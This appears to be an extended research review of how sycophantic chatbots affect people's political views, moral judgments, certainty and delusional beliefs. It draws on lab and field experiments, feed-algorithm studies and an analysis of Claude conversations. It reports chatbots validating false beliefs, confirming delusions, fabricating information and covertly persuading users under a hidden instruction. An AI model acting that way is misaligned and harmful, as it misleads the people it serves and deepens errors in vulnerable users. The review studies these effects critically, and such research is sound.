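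The conversations also lasted only two and a half to four minutes. Longer ones didn't produce more convergence, but we can't infer from this what an hour-long conversation or a year of conversations would do. The political conversations in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues were brief too, so length is unlikely to explain why the two sets of results differ. Payment is also unlikely to explain it, because Rathje and colleagues recruited from the same paid panel, Prolific, as Conlon and Schwardmann. Payment could still make both studies unrepresentative, because people who talk to a chatbot for money may care less about being told they are right than people who go looking for it.

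The table arranges the results by comparison.

| Comparison | Political and policy opinions | Choices in 30 decisions | Own conduct in a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, against no conversation on the topic | No significant rise in extremity (Rathje and colleagues) | Opposite sides 0.22 SD closer, or 0.134 SD with a correction for two-option choices | No data |
| Chatbot told to validate, against no conversation on the topic | 2.68 points more extreme, 4.04 points more certain (Rathje and colleagues) | No significant change | No data |
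| Chatbot told to validate, against ordinary assistant | No difference in how often opinions changed, in a small study (Naveed and Fain) | Opposite sides about 0.18 SD further apart | No data |
| Sycophantic chatbot, against neutral one | No data | No data | No more blame for the other person and no less perspective-taking (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| Sycophantic chatbot, against critical one | About 5 points more extreme (Rathje and colleagues) | No data | About 1 point out of 7 more in the right, 0.5 points less willing to make repairs (Cheng and colleagues) |

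### Political views and moral judgments

For political views, the first two rows matter most, because most people who ask an ordinary assistant about gun control would otherwise not have discussed it with anyone that day. One such conversation probably changes average extremity by less than 0.1 SD in either direction. The evidence is a null result on partisan issues, which could have missed a small increase, and clear convergence on less partisan questions. A chatbot instructed to validate people's politics does make their views more extreme, by perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 SD, and makes them more certain. That estimate applies only to products or users that produce a similar level of agreement. Most of the increase in extremity seems to come from one-sided facts, so a chatbot that is warm but presents both sides should have a smaller effect than its tone suggests.

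There is more reason to worry about people's judgments of their own conduct, but the size of the effect is less certain. Ordinary models have often sided with users who other people thought were wrong, and users who hear this end up much surer of themselves than users who hear criticism. The comparison missing from the first row, an ordinary assistant against no conversation, would show how much of that difference the chatbot creates. Until someone tests it, the best estimate depends on what the user would have done without the chatbot. The 0.6 SD difference that Cheng and colleagues found is a reasonable guide for a woman who would otherwise have called a blunt sister, but the effect is probably much smaller for one who would have called a loyal friend or thought about the argument alone.

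## Discount laboratory effects for ordinary use

Nearly all the chatbot effects in the last two sections come from experiments in which researchers chose the topic, paid people to discuss it and asked for their views minutes later. In ordinary life, most people never bring that topic to a chatbot, and those who do may only skim the answer. In a field experiment from November 2026, a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views over eight weeks of everyday use moved them about a tenth as far as a single openly persuasive conversation did. But that chatbot opposed its users, so forecasters can't simply divide estimates for sycophantic chatbots by ten.

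### Reaching people and convincing them

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey experiments on chatbots measure only acceptance, because every participant receives the message. The experimental setting probably makes acceptance more likely too. In their own experiments, Chen, Kalla and colleagues required participants to watch a persuasive video to the end and told them to pay careful attention.

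Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable ad on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent, but answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. These are guesses about ads, and they vary too much to settle how large the discount should be.

Getting people to talk to a political chatbot is harder still. When Chen and colleagues advertised conversations with their chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 wrote at least two messages. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have this problem. It could change the chatbot's instructions overnight, and the only limit would be how often conversations offered an opportunity for persuasion.

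### Eight weeks of quiet opposition

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested that situation. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 signed up. For four weeks, participants used an unmodified version and earned money for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get to know the product and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

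In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's earlier position on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do this only when the conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, money or automation, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into everyday talk about work and money, both of which they expected to make persuasion easier.

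The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot throughout. During the final survey, one of these groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income. The experiment therefore measured both a typical survey effect and a field effect on the same issue, with the same questions, in people from the same sample.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. Even then, only 60 percent of the stealth group ever saw the chatbot mention basic income, and it did so in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

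After eight weeks, the stealth chatbot had moved people 0.034 SD toward the side it argued for (95 percent confidence interval: almost exactly zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved people 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412). If the question about payments of $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure, the stealth chatbot would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21. As in the 2020 feed experiments, weeks of altered software barely changed average opinion.

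The effect also did not clearly grow over time. Each week, participants answered one of the questions about basic income, and the weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD with no upward trend. Slow growth to 0.034 SD would be hard to see in estimates this noisy, but growth toward 0.36 SD would have been visible.

The stealth group was also 0.12 SD more likely than users of the unmodified chatbot to say that their chatbot felt biased, and 0.13 SD more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them. They were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it and also less willing to recommend it to a friend. They sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the product about as much, but they were being paid to use it, so more of them might have left without payment.

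### Why the gap is about tenfold

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the stealth chatbot seldom had an opportunity to present its argument. To test this, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on the people it reached. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot had no effect on people who never heard its argument, the average effect came entirely from about half the group. The effect on that half was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.068 SD when calculated from unrounded figures.

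This is still less than a fifth of 0.36 SD. If rarity were the whole explanation, the people reached would have moved by 0.36 SD, and the average for everyone in the stealth group would have been about 0.18 SD, which is above the upper end of that average's confidence interval (0.069).

Exposure was also weak for the participants who did receive the argument. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The open conversation was entirely about basic income, and participants had to respond to its arguments. In the stealth conversations, the argument was an aside in an answer about something else, such as a household budget.

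People also answered the survey right after the open conversation, whereas a stealth argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had raised a suitable subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the estimate for everyone reached. This comparison is only suggestive, because these people may have differed in other ways, such as talking about money more often.

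| Whose views the estimate describes | Effect | Share of the open conversation's effect |
|---|---|---|
| People who had one open conversation, asked right afterwards | 0.36 SD | 100 percent |
| People the stealth chatbot reached, with a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD | About 40 percent |
| People the stealth chatbot reached at any point | 0.068 SD | About 19 percent |
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 SD | About 9 percent |

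The table, read from the bottom up, splits the tenfold gap into three parts. Failing to reach people accounts for a factor of about 2, fading of the effect may account for another 2, and the weakness of a short aside may account for the remaining 2.6. Only the first estimate comes from the randomized comparison.

Other results support the role of fading. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to stress social media's mental health benefits to half of them. Those people's views ended up 0.17 SD more favorable than those of people who got a balanced account. The difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was 0.03 SD, no longer significant, by the final survey about nine weeks after the instructions ended. In the British persuasion experiments described earlier, roughly 40 percent of a conversation's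 effect remained after a month. If the 0.36 SD effect faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.14 SD a month later, four times the stealth effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey that would have checked this but canceled it because the stealth effect was so small.

Hearing more of the argument didn't seem to persuade people more. The researchers replayed each person's pre-treatment conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but was no more persuaded. This evidence is weak, because the uncertainty in the comparison was about as large as the whole stealth effect.

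The chatbot could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment, the two models behind it shifted people's views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when the conversation was only about that topic.

### What changes when the chatbot agrees

When the woman who favors rent control asks a sycophantic chatbot about it, her question gives the chatbot an opening to agree, and the agreement can fill the whole answer instead of two sentences at the end. For people who often discuss politics with a chatbot, laboratory effects therefore need little discount for missed openings or short asides. They still need a discount for fading, although people who keep returning to a subject also keep renewing the effect.

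Averaged over all users, the effect on any one issue should be smaller than in the laboratory, because most people don't raise that issue with a chatbot. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.3 percent of conversations were about immigration and 0.04 percent were about abortion. People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. At those rates, at most about one person in five would have discussed immigration, and at most one in 38 would have discussed abortion. A chatbot that validates its users might make those who discuss immigration with it 0.15 SD more extreme on the issue, which is within the range estimated earlier from the gun control experiment. Even if none of that effect faded, the average over all users would be at most 0.03 SD.

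People also resist agreement less, because they tend to see a sycophantic chatbot as unbiased, as Rathje and colleagues found. Judging by the stealth group's answers, a company that secretly had its chatbot oppose users would risk losing some of them, while a company with an agreeable chatbot runs little of that risk. Training may widen this difference. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from stealth conversations and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. They then scored the stealth and open replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training that rewards user approval would therefore tend to weaken open opposition, and it also tends to strengthen agreement.

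However, less resistance doesn't mean that people's views move more. The 0.36 SD effect came from arguing against people, and in the candidate experiments opponents moved further than supporters did. The effects of sycophancy measured in surveys are therefore much smaller even before discounting. They are perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 SD for a chatbot told to validate political views, and an ordinary assistant had no significant effect on extremity.

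Agreement may also tell people little that they don't already know, and in the gun control research, one-sided facts changed attitudes rather than validation. Even new facts may mainly make people surer of what they already think, as the examples did in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle. The field experiment's questions about basic income measured what people supported but not how sure they were, so it doesn't show how much to discount an effect on certainty.

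The stealth chatbot argued about one policy, whereas sycophancy can affect every subject a person brings up. This breadth makes it more likely that some of her views will shift, but it doesn't make any one shift larger. If she discusses two of ten issues and becomes 3 points more extreme on each, her average extremity across all ten rises by 0.6 points. Breadth would matter more if agreement on many subjects gave her more confidence in her own judgment overall, which could make her surer about issues she had never discussed with the chatbot.

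### Three weeks of affirmation

The longest experiment on sycophancy tested for that kind of spillover. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, one of which followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group had none. Participants picked from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers had written so that uncritical support could do harm.

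Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on people's intellectual humility or on how favorably they rated themselves against the average person. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations inflated such ratings, but they compared different chatbots and measured the effect immediately. The sycophantic group felt no more certain than the neutral one, and its certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks.

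These results are evidence against the idea that certainty builds up with every affirming conversation, as it does in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. They don't refute the simulations, because those repeat one question a hundred times, while Ibrahim and colleagues' participants moved between topics with a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier conversations. The neutral version of the chatbot was also more neutral than most products, because a second step removed validating language from its answers, so a comparison with an ordinary assistant would probably have found even smaller differences.

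The effects that did appear involved participants' relationships with other people. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. They also came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for personal advice. In a separate study of 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version led people to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them, and to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

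This could matter for political and moral views in the long run, because friends and relatives are often the ones who tell a person that she is wrong. If she stops asking them, they have fewer chances to correct her when the chatbot wrongly agrees with her. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks of affirmation, people were slightly less satisfied with their time with others but didn't spend less time with them. Nobody knows whether they would after a year.

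### Familiarity and memory

Survey experiments could also understate a chatbot's effect, because participants are using it for the first time, while ordinary users may have months of history with theirs. Two longer experiments examined what familiarity and memory add.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no information about the person for a third. People rated both informed versions as much more personalized than the uninformed one.

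Feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a day, and people found it more competent and more useful as the week went on. None of these increases was significantly larger with personalization. On the first day, people were about 0.4 SD less inclined to take advice from either informed version, though the gap narrowed later in the week. The version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalize must have caused the initial reluctance, perhaps by making it presumptuous.

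Every group in the experiment chatted, so part of the increase over the week could come from something other than the conversations. Akbulut and colleagues also assigned the topic each day and didn't vary sycophancy. They warn that a chatbot that both knows a user's worldview and agrees with it might have a larger effect than either feature alone. This is plausible, given the earlier finding that memory profiles made several models more agreeable, but the experiment provides no evidence that memory has a large effect by itself.

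*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed about 2,000 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. In tests, turning this setting up also made the model much more sycophantic. In the first session, people rated the more eager versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the less eager ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, people grew sadder about the end of each week's conversations, especially with the more eager versions. Whether the chatbot remembered past conversations had no effect on how much people liked it.

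Studies that last one session may therefore overestimate how much people enjoy a warm chatbot and underestimate how attached they become to it. Neither result shows that their opinions change. Half of the participants discussed British policy, and Kirk and colleagues recorded their support for each policy before and after the conversation, but the main findings concern attachment and wellbeing. The chatbot argued for every policy regardless of the user's view, so it effectively agreed with users who already supported the policy. A new analysis of those users' answers could be informative.

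### The missing measurement

No study has yet measured how much more extreme or certain people's political and moral views become after weeks of using a sycophantic assistant, rather than a less sycophantic one, on subjects they choose themselves. Velez and colleagues had the right setting, but their chatbot opposed its users. Ibrahim and colleagues varied sycophancy for three weeks but supplied the topics and asked about personal life.

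No one has measured how much to discount the laboratory effects of sycophancy, and the tenfold figure is a poor estimate. That discount is probably too large for a person who discusses politics with a chatbot every week, because she reads the chatbot's agreement in full. It may be too small for the average user's view on a single issue, because most users never mention the issue.

Researchers could estimate the number on the platform that Velez and colleagues built by replacing the hidden instruction with one that changed how readily the chatbot agreed. The effect could be hard to detect, because many participants might never discuss the issue being measured. Velez and colleagues' estimate for basic income had a standard error of 0.018 SD, so an equally precise study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.05 SD. If only one participant in five discussed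 the issue, the effect on those who did would have to be 0.25 SD to produce that average, which is more than the gun control experiment found right after a conversation with a chatbot told to validate. Researchers would do better to ask each participant about the issues they were likely to raise. They could predict these from conversations before the treatment, much as Velez and colleagues predicted openings for basic income.

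## Ask who seeks agreement and who receives the most

A small average effect can mean a slight effect on everyone or a large effect on a few people, and most of the experiments above could not have distinguished the two. Research on feeds has found that exposure, at least, is very uneven, and that the most extreme material mostly reaches a small group of people who went looking for it. This pattern seems to hold partly for chatbots, but they also agree with people who never went looking for agreement.

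### The user's choice and the algorithm's

A liberal may read little conservative news on Facebook because her friends share little of it, because the algorithm ranks it low, or because she doesn't click on it. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, measured all three factors for 10.1 million American users who stated their ideology on their profiles. The researchers worked for Facebook, but said it placed no restrictions on the study's design or publication.

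If liberals had received serious news from random users, about 45 percent of it would have been cross-cutting, compared with 24 percent of the stories their friends shared. For conservatives, the figures were 40 and 35 percent. Ranking then made cross-cutting stories less likely to appear than like-minded ones, by 8 percent for liberals and 5 percent for conservatives. If 24 out of 100 stories shared by a liberal's friends were cross-cutting, ranking would lower that share to about 22.5 percent. Among the stories that appeared, liberals were 6 percent less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17 percent less likely.

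Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. That was true of conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm's ranking had a slightly larger effect than their clicks, and their friends had a far larger effect than either. Ranking and clicks also overlap, since the algorithm used people's past clicks to decide what to show them.

On a search engine, what users see depends less on their friends and more on what they type. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used a browser extension to save the Google results that volunteers saw around the 2018 and 2020 elections. Each news site got a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. In 2020, the results that strong Republicans and strong Democrats saw differed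 by an average of 0.037, the results they clicked on by 0.096, and all the news sites they visited by 0.134. The gap was larger where people had more control over what they read. Differences in what people searched for explained part of the small gap in what they saw.

Neither study shows what people would have read or watched without an algorithm. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to find out. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top suggestion. The partisanship of the person's own choices minus that of the recommended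 videos is an estimate of how much partisanship comes from the person.

The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

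*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* reports a slight drift the other way. As automated accounts posing as very right-wing viewers followed successive recommendations, the average slant of the videos rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. For very left-wing accounts, it went from −0.75 to −0.79. Both studies found that the algorithm had only a small effect, though in opposite directions. The audit had no real viewers to compare with, so it can't show whether a person with the same tastes would have drifted further when choosing videos on their own.

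The comparison with real people has a weakness too, because their histories included videos found through earlier recommendations. Some of what looks like preference may therefore be the algorithm's past influence. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also collected their data after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce the spread of borderline content.

### A small audience that went looking

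Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in the second half of 2020. Only 6 percent watched any video from an extremist channel, such as one run by a white nationalist. About seven people, or 0.6 percent of participants, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on these channels. The exact share is uncertain with so few people, but it is hard to doubt that a small group did most of the viewing.

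These viewers had mostly chosen the channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of the views, and about half of all visits to extremist videos came from outside YouTube. Many participants had answered questions about women and race in a 2018 survey, and those who expressed the most hostility toward women later spent much more time on extremist channels. The videos they watched in 2020 can't have caused those answers, although earlier videos might have.

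Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", in which someone follows a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel when they don't already subscribe to any channel of that kind. This happened to 3 percent of participants and made up 0.01 percent of video visits. They treat these figures as a lower bound, and note that YouTube may already have radicalized susceptible people before 2019. Liu and colleagues make a similar point in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Subscriptions show what a person wants now, but a recommendation may have introduced them to it.

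The same concentration appears on other platforms. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election. Demand for fringe content also persists when a source disappears. After the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users' total consumption of such content did not noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites.

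Budak and colleagues argue that because the effects of most messages fade quickly, harm is more likely to build up in the few people who see such material constantly than in a typical user. They therefore want platforms to report exposure among the heaviest consumers as well as the average. The same advice applies to chatbots, for which the published figures are mostly counts of conversations.

### Agreement without looking for it

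A person has to find an extremist channel before watching it, but can get a chatbot's agreement without looking for it. Suppose a man who has never visited a partisan website asks a chatbot to help him write to his landlord, and mentions that landlords are all crooks. The chatbot writes the letter and also supports his political opinion, which he hadn't asked it to do, by saying that his anger is understandable given how landlords exploit tenants. He may not discount this support as he would a partisan channel's, since participants in several experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

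Such support can reach people whom extremist channels never would. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on surveys in 70 countries, 67 percent of respondents said they used AI for emotional support at least monthly. That is over ten times the share of Chen and colleagues' participants who watched at least one extremist video. The comparison is loose, because an hour of white-nationalist video is much stronger than a sympathetic sentence about landlords, and ordinary chatbots' political answers tend to be milder than hardliners' own views. The support therefore reaches many people but probably affects most of them only weakly.

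The effect could be stronger for people who keep returning to one idea. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out that influence between a person and a feed runs mostly one way, whereas a chatbot's user shapes each answer, which then shapes what the user says next. They write that in most reported cases of delusions linked to chatbots, people began with harmless everyday use and drifted gradually. Unlike subscribers to extremist channels, these people had not gone looking for a strange belief.

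### False beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how often this happens, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer app during one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace the person's value judgments with the chatbot's, or lead the person to act against their own values. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

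About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort reality. In these, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or gave the user fabricated information. In 0.048 percent of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, for example by acting on it. This second group includes conversations that the researchers rated as moderate, so it isn't a subset of the first.

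Sycophantic validation was the most common cause, and outright fabrication was rare. In one cluster of conversations, users thought that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In another, users described themselves as prophets or divine beings, and Claude agreed. Most users in the moderate and severe conversations sought validation and built on each answer, and most of these conversations escalated.

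The people who received the most validation were often asking for it, which resembles what Chen and colleagues found on YouTube. But a chatbot helps to create the story, rather than supplying something that already exists, as YouTube does with an extremist video. Sharma and colleagues also had no equivalent of the automated YouTube accounts. To separate the user's contribution from the model's, they would have needed to compare these conversations with similar ones involving a less agreeable model.

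Conversations about values, by contrast, mostly stayed at the same level instead of escalating. Users asked whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them or who was to blame. Claude gave firm verdicts on partners, relatives and public figures, and users seldom objected. The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. They could have detected one only if the user had said so in the same conversation, so this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

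About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated as having moderate or severe potential harm of some kind, compared with about 5 percent of those on society and culture and under 1 percent of those on software. An average over all Claude conversations therefore understates the rate in the ones that matter most for moral and political views.

The rates of severe cases are uncertain. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale in over 95 percent of cases, but this test is lenient because calling a moderate case severe would count as a match. When only one conversation in 1,300 is severe, a few such errors could change the estimate a lot. The screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

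### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorting reality. This doesn't tell us how many people have them, because the study didn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Over a month,

people affected = all conversations × 0.00076 ÷ severe conversations per affected person.

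In 30 days, the chatbot would have 3 billion conversations, 2.28 million of them severe. The table shows how the number of people affected depends on how often each of them has a severe conversation. The last column shows how many of them researchers could expect to find in a random sample of 3,000 users, assuming the chatbot has 100 million users.

| Severe conversations per affected person in a month | People affected | Share of users | Expected number among 3,000 users |
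|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,280,000 | 2.3 percent | 68 |
| 10 | 228,000 | 0.23 percent | 7 |
| 60 | 38,000 | 0.04 percent | 1 |

The same rate per conversation could mean that one user in 44 has a single bad conversation in a month, which many might dismiss, or that 38,000 people have their delusions confirmed twice a day. Even if every affected person's views moved by one SD, the average over all users would move by only 0.023 SD in the top row and 0.0004 SD in the bottom row. An experiment as precise as the eight-week study of stealth persuasion would probably detect neither shift.

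The true figure probably lies below the top row. Sharma and colleagues found that potential harm was more common in conversations with users who seemed dependent on the chatbot or emotionally attached to it, and these users are likely to return often. But this evidence is indirect and doesn't show how strongly the severe conversations cluster.

In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 out of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Nobody outside the company has checked this estimate. As Au Yeung and colleagues note, it also can't show whether AI had anything to do with the symptoms, and some people in any group that large would have psychosis or mania without a chatbot. The clustering problem applies here too. The total for a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week,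 to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

### The debate over "AI psychosis"

Clinicians disagree about what these cases are. "AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognized diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or get worse during intensive chatbot use. Most reported patients have delusions, often grandiose, without the hallucinations or disordered speech common in other psychoses. Some researchers therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

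Au Yeung and colleagues set out the case for and against a separate diagnosis. A diagnosis would prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use, give researchers shared criteria and put pressure on developers. It might also describe something new, since people have long had delusions about technology, but until recently the technology couldn't contribute to them. But doctors can already record chatbot use as a trigger under existing diagnoses, and the label implies a cause that nobody has established. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness.

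Reports that begin with known cases can't show how common the problem is. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. Everyone in the analysis was already delusional, so it shows how chatbots respond to delusional users but not how many users become delusional.

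Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients and found that AI-induced psychosis was rare overall and most common in people having their first episode of psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). First-episode patients made up 61 percent of the cases, according to Dolan's *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (2026). This suggests that the people most at risk often have no psychiatric history that a company or doctor could use to identify them. But the records include only the chatbot use that patients mentioned and clinicians wrote down, and they can't show whether the chatbot use or the illness came first.

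Short tests of chatbots may miss how these episodes develop. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that risk builds up over hundreds of exchanges, while most safety tests last one to several turns. In suicide and self-harm tests that OpenAI published in October 2025, an August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as conversations grew longer. An October version did better in long conversations. The heaviest users may therefore get the weakest protection, although developers can evidently improve it.

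Delusions are also a poor guide to political opinions. Believing you are a prophet is very different from having grown too sure about rent control, even if a chatbot validated both beliefs. Cases of delusion are mainly useful for forecasting opinions because they show that the average effect can stay near zero while a few people change drastically.

### Surer after using AI

Less dramatic changes in certainty may be much more common. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* reports on surveys of just over 2,000 people in two groups. When asked about their important beliefs, 44.5 percent said AI made them more certain, and 38.5 percent said social media did. The difference in doubt was proportionally much larger, since 4.8 percent said AI made them doubt their beliefs and 13.9 percent said social media did.

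The project attributes the result to sycophancy, but other explanations are also plausible. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism and gets an accurate answer should become more certain that they don't. People also bring different questions to chatbots than to social media, and they may misjudge what changed their minds. Still, the lack of doubt is consistent with the experiments in which sycophancy caused harm mostly by leaving mistakes uncorrected.

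People who scored higher on a measure of delusional thinking were more likely to use AI to validate beliefs that others had dismissed. The correlation was 0.37, which means that one measure accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in the other, so many people don't fit the pattern. People with higher scores were also more likely to find the chatbot's support patronizing or suspicious. Apparently, someone can seek agreement and distrust it at the same time, so listeners can't simply be divided into trusting and wary.

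The survey's most alarming figure is that 13.7 percent of respondents said they had seen AI distort a close friend's or partner's sense of reality. Because each respondent was reporting on several people, the share of people affected could be much lower. If everyone has ten close friends and cases are spread evenly, a rate of 1.5 percent would produce about the same figure (1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14 percent). Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as distortion.

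### What companies earn from agreement

How much chatbots agree with people in future depends partly on what companies gain from it. In their Miami Herald commentary, *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel expect advertising to push chatbots toward flattery. By February 2026, ChatGPT had begun showing ads to hundreds of millions of free users, and within six weeks the ads were bringing in money at a rate of over $100 million a year. OpenAI has promised that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel think this promise doesn't address the problem, because ads can encourage flattery even if advertisers don't control any answer. If revenue depends on how long people stay, companies will favor whatever keeps them talking in many small design decisions.

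The history of feeds supports their argument, and user ratings of Claude are consistent with it. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and so did those in which users had adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, which they often regretted. Users thus seem to rate harmful conversations highly unless they notice the harm. A company that trained directly on these ratings would push its model toward validating false beliefs, even if it sold no ads.

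Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, a newsletter article, goes further and calls the reinforcement of users' beliefs a retention strategy. It cites the Center for Democracy & Technology's list of 37 manipulative design patterns that could apply to chatbots, but a list of possible patterns is not evidence that companies made chatbots agreeable to keep users.

The opposing argument is that people pay for answers that work. About 40 percent of the Claude conversations in the December sample were about software, where a programmer who accepts bad code soon finds that it doesn't work. A company that sells one model for many purposes has reason to avoid training it to accept mistakes. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 77.4 percent of people agreed that AI should offer other viewpoints or corrections when users discuss inaccurate topics, although 37 percent named validation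 and understanding as a main benefit. When people in the 30-decision experiment could compare an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one, they slightly preferred the ordinary one.

Companies also don't have to train directly on user approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to get Claude to validate users or make decisions for them. Selecting the answers the reward model preferred barely changed the share that were harmful. The reward model favored validation much less than users' own ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage it. Companies also face outside pressure. In December 2025, the US National Association of Attorneys General warned leading AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" AI endangers the public.

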